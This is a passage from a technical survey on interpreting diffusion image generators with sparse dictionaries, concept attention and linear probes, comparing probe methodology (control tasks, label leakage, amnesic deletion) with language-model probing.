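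A block in the U-Net's encoder seems to set the composition. Removing its contribution changed the size, orientation and framing of objects, and its features match elements such as party decorations or people in the background. One decoder block adds local details such as buttons and collars. The next adds colour and texture, and turning on one of its features can give a pirate's face tiger stripes without changing the rest of the scene. The researchers could not determine the bottleneck's role because changing its features had only subtle effects.

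The progression from composition to texture resembles the one across StyleGAN's layers. It also resembles the one across denoising steps in Tinaz's experiments, except that here it occurs within a single pass.

To measure the effects, Surkov and colleagues ran the generator twice from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "bunny" and "pig". They then took the features that differed most between the two runs and moved them from one run into the other. Edits to colour, material, background and style mostly used features from the texture block, and edits to objects mostly used features from the detail block. Few came from the composition block, despite its large effect elsewhere. A likely reason is that two pictures made from the same noise and nearly the same prompt already share a composition, so that block's features barely differ between them.

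Dictionaries trained on one-step generation also worked for four-step generation and for the original Stable Diffusion XL, which takes 20 steps or more. The directions therefore apply at more than one noise level, at least in this family of models.

### Locating a named concept in FLUX

Someone who knows which concept to look for may not need labels or a dictionary. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) locates a concept in FLUX.1, a model that uses joint attention, by adding a word for the concept as an extra text token.

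The word, say "dragon", passes through the same layers and weights as the prompt. At each attention layer it gathers information from the image and from the other added words, but the image and the prompt ignore it, so the picture stays the same. The method then compares the attention layer's output for each image location, $o_x$, with its output for each word, $o_w$:

$$\phi = \mathrm{softmax}\big(o_x\, o_w^{\top}\big)$$

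The softmax runs over the words, so each location divides its score between "dragon", "sky", "grass" and whatever else is on the list.

Helbling and colleagues tested this on photographs with noise added. The scores are mean IoU in percent, and none of the methods trains on labelled outlines:

| Method | Network | ImageNet objects | Pascal, one class per photo | Pascal, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
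| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Ordinary attention to the prompt | FLUX.1 | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| Attention to the prompt (DAAM) | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| Self-attention | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |

The first two rows use the same network, so the gain comes from comparing outputs instead of attention weights. Moderate noise, around timestep 500 of 1,000, worked best. Later layers did better than earlier ones, but Helbling and colleagues used only the blocks that keep image and text separate. These make up the first third of FLUX.1, so the result doesn't conflict with a peak in the middle of the network.

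In the single-object tests, the method was given the name of the object in each photograph, so it had to locate a dog, for example, but not detect whether the photograph contained one. Each location divides its score among the listed words, so one word always ranks as the best match, even if none of them fits. Like a supervised probe, the method finds only the concepts that someone names.

### Larger dictionaries and traced connections

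Work from 2026 extends dictionary learning to diffusion transformers. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains 150 dictionaries on two one-step generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, the sparsity rule and the treatment of the input. Each dictionary has 18,432 features for 1,152 channels.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still be nearly useless for finding concepts. One explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features. In a sample of its features, only 0.5% were active in at least 64 different pictures, the minimum for the study's search tool. In every comparison, dictionaries used more of their features when the offset $b$ was initialized to the average activation.

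Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, used transcoders to study how features affect one another. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders, but they predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. This lets researchers calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one. In six comparisons on FLUX.1, transcoders matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features.

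Over a four-step run, the share of these contributions that came from the text side fell from 89.9% to 5.4%. Consistent with this, suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. A slower version of FLUX.1 showed the same shift towards the image side, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium shifted about half as much. Tinaz and colleagues' finding that content is decided early, made on a 2022 U-Net, therefore also holds for newer designs.

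Mazur and colleagues also found that suppressing one feature is often not enough to correct an image. FLUX.1 tends to make a stop sign red even when the prompt specifies white. Over eight prompts of this kind, it used the requested colour 36.2% of the time. Suppressing the feature for red raised this to 56.2%. Also suppressing three text features that fed into the red feature raised the rate to 82.1%, but this also destroyed the object in 13.8% of the pictures.

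### How features get their names

The features in a dictionary come without names, and every way of naming them relies on another model. Surkov and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, 14 pictures per feature. Some pictures didn't activate the feature, and the others activated it with increasing strength. GPT-4o's captions for the composition block include "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". The researchers found the captions unsatisfactory for the other three blocks, whose features have subtler effects.

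They tested the composition captions by generating pictures from the 100 prompts closest to each one. The corresponding feature was active in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% for random prompts. The captions are therefore informative, but a feature called "sneakers" may well be inactive in some pictures of sneakers.

Tinaz and colleagues avoided using language models to name features because these models can invent objects and are too slow for more than a few dozen pictures per feature. They used a detector and a segmenter instead, which can process thousands of pictures but can name only things that have an outline, so the researchers had to identify styles by inspecting pictures themselves. Xu's group does not name features. It averages the image embeddings of the patches that activate each feature most, then finds the feature whose average is closest to the embedding of a typed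 query. Subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" stops the search from returning a feature for dresses in general.

Some features shouldn't be named after objects, because they respond to position. Tinaz and colleagues found features that activate only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture shows. Activations certainly contain information about position, since Surkov and colleagues trained linear probes that predicted a location's row and column from SDXL Turbo's activations with 96% to 99% accuracy.

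All these names describe what activates a feature, which can differ from what the feature does. In FLUX.1, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and suppresses the features for cats. Anyone naming it from examples would call it "dog". Reversing it and weakening the dog features turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures, compared with 2.8% for removing the dog features alone. In language models, *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that what activates a feature and what it causes differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features for which both could be interpreted reliably.

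### Stability and the comparison with supervised probes

If two training runs on the same activations produce different dictionaries, the features reflect the training run as well as the generator. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened, but they trained each of their dictionaries only once. Surkov's dictionaries gave similar features from one denoising step to the next, but that tests a single dictionary on changing inputs. Stability across training runs remains largely untested for image generators.

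A dictionary feature should rarely beat a supervised linear probe at detecting a concept. Apart from the cut-off, both are weighted sums of the same channels, but training optimizes the probe's weights for that concept and the feature's weights for reconstruction. *Revelio* comes closest to comparing the two, but it scored its dictionaries by the spread of labels and its classifier by accuracy, so the scores can't be compared directly.

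The evidence for steering is more direct. Xu and colleagues compared a single retrieved feature with a direction computed from a pair of generated pictures, one with the requested change and one without. On 1,000 edits, such as making a table wooden, features from the best dictionaries achieved 78% to 86% of that direction's effect, depending on the generator, without needing the second picture. For both methods, the researchers picked the best strength for each picture afterwards. This would make even a random direction look somewhat useful, and the benchmark doesn't include one for comparison.

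Surkov and colleagues got a better result for features. They compared moving features between pictures with moving single channels or the whole difference in activations. For the same disturbance to the original picture, moving features came closer to the requested change in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting objects, where the object sometimes reappeared elsewhere in the picture. They still describe moving the whole difference as highly effective, and their results with features approached that method's as they moved more of them.

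None of these experiments compares a supervised probe with a dictionary on the same concept, activations and metric. With thousands of labels, the probe should do better, but with only a handful, picking one of the dictionary's existing features might work better than fitting the probe's 1,280 weights.

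## How probing an image generator differs from probing a language model

Researchers developed most of the standard checks on probes while studying language models, where the correct answer usually exists before the probe runs. A typical probe takes the activations at one word and predicts that word's part of speech, which annotators have already marked. Other probes test for facts about the world that the text describes. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no information about the rules, then probed its activations for the state of every square. The moves so far determine the state of the board, so the researchers could compute the correct answer at any point in a game.

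An image probe often has to predict a property of a picture that doesn't exist yet, as Chen's foreground probes did at step 5 of 15. This difference from language-model probing isn't absolute, because a noised photograph already contains the property being probed, and some language-model probes predict later outcomes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses activations from a chain of reasoning to predict whether inserting them into another run will lead to a correct answer.

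### Whether the information must be present

With a GAN, we know before fitting any probe that the information is there. Bau and colleagues point out that a layer's feature map has everything needed to finish the picture, so it "certainly contains the information" about any visible object. Let $r$ be the complete feature map, $f$ the remaining layers and $m$ the segmenter that labels the picture $x$. The label is then

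$$y = m(x) = m(f(r)),$$

which depends on $r$ alone. A probe of unlimited complexity could score perfectly by running the remaining layers and then the segmenter, and its score would reveal nothing about the layer. A linear probe can't do this, so its score shows whether the layer encodes the object in a simple form.

The argument requires a full feature map and a generator that takes no further input after that layer. Progressive GAN is such a generator. StyleGAN feeds $w$ and noise into every later layer, so a middle feature map may lack information such as the colour scheme. In any GAN, a single location, a single channel or an average over locations may lack information that the full feature map contains.

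*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) similarly argues for text that if a layer preserves its whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. But a language model doesn't need to preserve everything, and can drop a word's part of speech at a late layer if that no longer helps to predict the text.

One layer of a diffusion network can lack the information as well. Apart from any fresh noise, a denoising step computes

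$$x_{t-1} = a_t\, x_t + b_t\, \hat\epsilon,$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are preset numbers and $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction. The noisy latent $x_t$ goes directly into the next step, without passing through any layer. In a U-Net, shortcuts also carry feature maps around the bottleneck. A sofa that is already visible in the noisy latent can therefore reach the finished picture even if the probed layer contains no trace of it. This is most likely near the end of generation, when the latent is nearly clean.

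When a linear probe fails on a full Progressive GAN layer, the information is thus present but in the wrong form for the probe. On a diffusion layer, the information may also be missing. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) give this caution about their own low scores in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*.

Researchers should also compare a diffusion probe with a probe on the network's inputs, since the noisy latent and the prompt can already determine the picture. Liang and colleagues did this for image classes and found that a probe could read the class from the noisy DINOv2 features almost as well before they entered the generator as near its end.

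*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* makes such a comparison in diffusion models that produce driving routes instead of pictures. The models generated 16 routes for each traffic scene, and probes were trained to predict which would turn out best. A linear probe on the starting noise was close to chance at ranking pairs of routes. After a single pass through one of the networks, a linear probe ranked 64.7% of pairs correctly when the planner used one camera and 59.2% when it used four.

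A nonlinear probe on the starting noise did better than the linear one. With one camera, the routes it chose were off by 3.26 metres on average, compared with 3.76 for a random choice and 3.09 for the linear probe after one pass through the network. The noise therefore already contained some of the information, and the network made it easier to read.

### More coordinates to choose from

A language-model probe has two coordinates, the token position and the layer. A diffusion probe has an image location, a layer and a noise level, and often a choice between two passes through the network. Many text-to-image models run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then exaggerate the difference:

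$$\hat\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

This is called classifier-free guidance, and the strength $s$ is often around 7. The two passes have different activations, so a study has to specify which pass it probed. The prompt still influences the empty-prompt pass, because earlier guided steps have already shaped the noisy latent.

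The choice matters even more for interventions. An edit that changes the prompted pass's prediction by $\delta$ changes the combined prediction by $s\delta$, but only by $\delta$ if it changes both passes equally. At a guidance strength of 7, editing only the prompted pass therefore has seven times the effect of editing both. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, edited only the prompted pass, so their edit strengths aren't directly comparable with those of a study that edited both.

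Location also predicts content better in images than in text, where the seventh word of a sentence could be almost anything. The middle of a portrait is nearly always a face, so a probe can score well by detecting location alone.

Researchers usually fit a new probe for each layer, and work on language models supports this. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 language models. The cosine between a concept's direction at the start and at the end of a stretch of layers where it was forming averaged only 0.285, whereas estimation error alone would have left it near 0.97. In a diffusion model, the direction may also change with the noise level.

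### How a search inflates the best score

Chen and colleagues fitted 240 probes for each property, and picking the highest-scoring of so many probes tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose 240 probes all have a true accuracy of 80%, and we test each on 200 images. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best probe would score about 88% on average, then fall back to about 80% on new images. Probes at neighbouring layers and steps make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller.

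The remedy is to choose the layer and noise level on one set of images and report the score on another. Zhan and colleagues did this for their seven physical properties. The driving study chose its probe settings by cross-validation and kept all recordings from the same drive together. In one of its planners, the best layer changed from step to step, so the study gave that planner's probe all the layers at once.

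Even a carefully chosen layer or noise level may be little better than its neighbours. In one of the decoder layers that Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues tested on plankton, accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.6% at all six timesteps from 1 to 100. Differences this small are weak evidence of which noise level is best. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes an extreme case in small sequence models, where several layers had perfect or nearly perfect scores, so the "best" layer depended on how the software broke ties.

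Zaleska and colleagues say they ranked Stable Diffusion's layers by probe accuracy on the training images. This ranking may favor layers with more channels, because probes on those layers have more weights and can fit the training data more closely. The layers they selected for gender and age edits are in blocks with 1,280 channels, the most in the network. But their test scores also peak near the middle of the network, so channel count is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

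In the larger Stable Diffusion XL, researchers tried to turn pictures of "the USA president" into pictures of Barack Obama. Editing the 20 layers with the best probe scores succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Editing all 70 layers succeeded 91% of the time but changed the rest of the picture more. Probe scores therefore helped identify which layers to edit.

A better control would use random layers from the same part of the network. In Henry's first comparison, the chosen layers did better in 69.2% of 493 cases. When Henry compared them with other layers at a similar position, this fell to 53.3%, no better than chance. The advantage had come from using later layers in general, and Henry withdrew several claims from the first version of the paper.

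### Labels that come from another model

Many language-model studies get their labels from rules or human annotators, while image studies mostly use labels produced by another model, such as a segmenter. The effect of label errors depends on whether they are predictable. If a segmenter mislabels a random 10% of pixels, even a perfect probe agrees with it on only 90% of pixels. But if it consistently labels paintings as windows, a probe can learn the same mistake, because paintings are visible in the image. The probe can then agree with the segmenter completely and appear to have found a representation of windows.

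The problem gets worse when researchers also use the labelling model to evaluate an intervention. *GAN Dissection* uses one segmenter to name the channels, guide the search for channels with a causal effect, and measure how many objects remain after ablation. If the segmenter labels a leafy texture as a tree, the search can find channels for that texture, and the final count will seem to confirm that they draw trees. Chen and colleagues also used the same two networks to label the training pictures and score the edited ones. Interventions often damage pictures, and Bau and colleagues found that segmenters are likely to be wrong on damaged pictures.

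These results are unlikely to be only labelling errors, since readers can see in the published examples that the trees have gone or the motorbike has moved. The measured size of the effect is less certain. Bau and colleagues had people compare pictures only when testing the artifact repairs. Zaleska and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by labelling their pictures with a classifier based on CLIP and scoring the results with FairFace, a separate network for age, gender and race. Two networks can still share a bias, so human ratings of a sample are a useful further check.

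Yamamoto and colleagues faced a stronger form of the problem. They trained a language model to answer questions about a picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer. They then trained a small addition to the generator so that the language model would give a chosen answer, such as "pencil" when asked what medium the picture was made in. This second round of training could have altered the activations enough to produce the chosen answer without changing the picture in the intended way.

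To test for this, they had a separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judge the finished pictures. Under their strictest limit on how much a picture could change overall, it found the requested attribute in 40.6% of pictures, compared with 16.4% when they replaced the reader with a vision-language model that saw only a preview of the picture. The generator was therefore producing the attribute in some pictures, not just causing false detections by the reader, although no one has checked the judge's verdicts against human ones.

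### When the prompt gives the answer away

If half of the prompts in a dataset contain "face", a probe can predict which pictures have faces by detecting the word in the activations, without any information about the picture. This problem is most serious when each label describes a whole image. A prompt rarely specifies which pixels a face will cover, so a probe needs information beyond the prompt to outline the face accurately.

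One test is to use an empty prompt, as the studies by Zhan, Linhardt and Kim all did. This works well with noised photographs but is less useful for studying generation, because the model makes different pictures without a prompt.

A better test during generation is to use one prompt with many random seeds, so that the prompt can't help to tell the pictures apart. Zaleska and colleagues generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled each by the gender, age or race that appeared, and fitted linear probes to the averaged activations. The probes could classify these attributes, which the prompts didn't specify, and did so better after self-attention layers than after the cross-attention layers that bring in the text.

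Editing the activations gave a similar result. These figures measure the distance from an even split between groups in Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures, so lower is better:

| Edit | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| After cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| After self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

The two edited rows use the same transformer blocks, so the position of those blocks can't explain the difference. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that self-attention turns small cues in the starting noise into a consistent person. However, they had to relax the test for rare groups. For old people, they added prompts such as "a person with gray hair", so the label could again be partly predicted from the prompt.

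They also trained probes to distinguish a woman who appeared by chance from one the prompt had asked for, and did the same for men and for people with dark hair. On new pictures, the probes were right 70.5% of the time for women, 62.1% for men and 88.6% for dark hair, where guessing would give 50%. The activations may therefore contain traces of the prompt, but the pictures may differ as well, since a model asked for dark hair may draw it darker than it otherwise would. Directions for balancing gender worked equally well whether or not the prompts they were learned from specified gender.

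A third option is to test the probe on prompts it wasn't trained on. This catches a probe that has memorised particular prompts, but not one that detects the word "face", since new prompts can contain the same word. Yamamoto and colleagues went further by separating questions about details in the prompt from questions about details that the generator had added, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt was "capital letter a". They tested 3,000 questions of each kind on 1,000 new pictures.

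Accuracy on prompted details barely changed between steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, while accuracy on added details tended to rise. The reader did poorly in a control that gave it activations from the wrong picture. That control replaces both the picture and the prompt, so it doesn't rule out guesses based on the prompt, such as an orange sky in a beach scene at sunset. The rise in accuracy is stronger evidence against such guessing, because the prompt stays the same throughout generation. The rise was largest for textures, clothing, colours and the exact identity of objects, and small for layout, lighting and viewpoint, which the reader could identify early on.

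The driving study used the same principle as the single-prompt test. For each scene, it subtracted the average over its 16 routes from both the activations and the quality scores, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising an easy scene.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may learn a task by itself instead of revealing what a layer encodes. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang assigned every word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because the labels are random, a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

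They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising. Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. A linear probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

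Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and are hard to extend to whole sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes the more basic objection that a high control score need not come from the probe, because the layer contains the identity of each word, which is all the control task requires. The paper's own method scored 74.5% on a control task, although its other experiments suggested that the method was poor at learning tasks by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, given the activations, which is higher when a probe has to memorise the labels.

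Shuffling the labels is a simpler control than a control task, but it doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise. A probe trained on shuffled labels can't beat guessing on new data, however much it memorises, because the memorised labels don't recur there as they do in a control task. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels to check that a language-model probe's score depends on a real link between activations and labels. It also trains a separate classifier on the surface features of the text, to find out how much a probe could predict without the model. For an image generator, the equivalent is a classifier trained on the noisy latent.

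Images have no vocabulary, but a control for an image probe can use locations in place of words. The study of chain-of-thought activations similarly used positions in a chain of reasoning. In one control, the researchers gave every activation vector at a given position the same random label, so a probe could succeed by recognising the position. In another, they shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserved any tendency for success at that position. All 50 of the study's main probes scored higher than this second control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1.

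For portraits, the second control would swap labels between pictures at each location. A probe that had learned only that faces tend to be in the middle would do as well on the swapped labels as on the original ones. This would be a demanding test for face-part probes, because generators encode location, as Surkov and colleagues found in SDXL Turbo.

Image studies have mostly used simpler controls. Chen and colleagues used an untrained network, Ban and colleagues shuffled the object positions, and Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues subtracted the score they got with shuffled labels. Tritrong's test with meaningless shapes came closest to a control task, but it used only nonlinear networks and did not measure selectivity.

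### A probe for the noise level

*Mean Mode Screaming* has one of the most thorough sets of controls in this literature. It probes a 400-layer diffusion transformer that, unlike most diffusion models, does not receive the noise level as an input and has to infer it from the noisy latent. The probe tests where that information goes.

The researcher took ImageNet photographs, compressed them, and mixed each with a random share of noise, $t$, between 0 and 1. Image and text tokens pass through the same layers of this network. At selected layers, linear probes predicted $t$ from the average of the image tokens, from a measure of how much those tokens differ from one another, or from the average of the text tokens.

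The input's own statistics are the main rival explanation for a good score on the image tokens. If the compressed images have a variance of 1, the mixture's variance is

$$(1-t)^2 + t^2.$$

This is 1 for a clean image and 0.5 when image and noise have equal shares. It is 0.68 at both $t = 0.2$ and $t = 0.8$, so variance alone can't identify $t$, but combined with other statistics it could come close. The paper therefore measures how much the activations add to a prediction from input statistics:

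$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{SSE}_{\text{input}+h}}{\mathrm{SSE}_{\text{input}}}$$

SSE is the sum of squared errors, and $h$ stands for the activations. If the input statistics leave an error of 10 and adding the activations reduces it to 1, the result is 0.9. In the trained network, the activations removed nearly all of the error left by the input statistics.

Image tokens in the early layers of the untrained network already contained much of the information about the noise level, so a high score there partly reflects the noisy input. Training made this information last through the network, with nearly perfect scores for the image tokens at every layer tested. The text tokens start with no information about the noise, but after only a few layers of the trained network, a probe could predict the noise level from them. This is the strongest evidence that the trained network moves the information between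 tokens.

Probing for this property avoids several common problems. The labels are exact, and the text could not reveal them because the noise level was random. Many layers scored almost equally well, so there is little reason to single out the best one.

The probe can't show that the network uses the average of the image tokens to determine the noise level. The differences between tokens also predicted the noise level, so the average isn't the only source of that information. Removing the average during training made the model learn less well, but it also removed other information about the whole picture, which could explain the result.

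### From readable to used

The Othello study tested whether the model used the information its probe found, with an intervention much like the one Chen and colleagues later applied to pictures. The researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then checked whether the model's next moves were legal on the altered board. The rules of Othello determine exactly which moves are legal, so the researchers needed no other model to judge the result, and a side effect elsewhere on the board would show up as a wrong move. An edited picture has no such list of correct answers, so side effects are harder to score.

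The Othello work also shows how much a linear probe depends on the choice of label. Linear probes did poorly at classifying discs as black or white, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they did well at classifying discs as the current player's or the opponent's. A failed linear probe on an image generator might likewise need a different label, such as which of two objects is nearer instead of how far away each one is. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the test to seven language models and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

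Editing a property shows that the model responds to it. To test whether the model needs it, researchers remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. They fitted a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, fitted another, and repeated this until no linear probe beat guessing. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it had done 94% of the time before:

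| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Correct words afterwards | Correct words after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase well, but deleting that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Comparing against random deletions matters most for grammatical relations, where the deletion left only 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions and almost any deletion of that size would have ruined the predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deleting the property harmed predictions, though six is too few to rule out a correlation.

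Many studies delete only the probe's own direction. For a direction $\hat w$ of length 1, this replaces the activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w.$$

Jiang shows that deleting the direction a probe uses usually leaves the information in place. Suppose a layer stores the same value twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second copy. In every case Jiang checked, a refitted probe recovered its original accuracy. Deleting directions until no linear probe worked reduced the accuracy of two pretrained language models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with under 3% for random deletions of the same size. The layer where deletion did the most damage was also several blocks earlier than the layer where the probe scored best.

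Studies of image generators have mostly added directions or changed them, and those that removed something have usually judged the result only by the image. When Bau and colleagues switched off 20 tree channels in a church generator, nearly half of the tree pixels remained. A new probe trained on the other 492 channels could have shown whether they still encoded the trees.

Fully removing a property is also harder in a diffusion model. In a Progressive GAN, everything passes through each layer, so erasing a property at one layer removes it from the rest of the computation, at least in the forms the probes can detect. In a diffusion model, shortcuts can carry the property around the edited layer, and the noisy latent can bring it back at the next denoising step. Researchers would have to erase it from every route at every step, refit the probes each time, and compare the result with random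 deletions of the same size.
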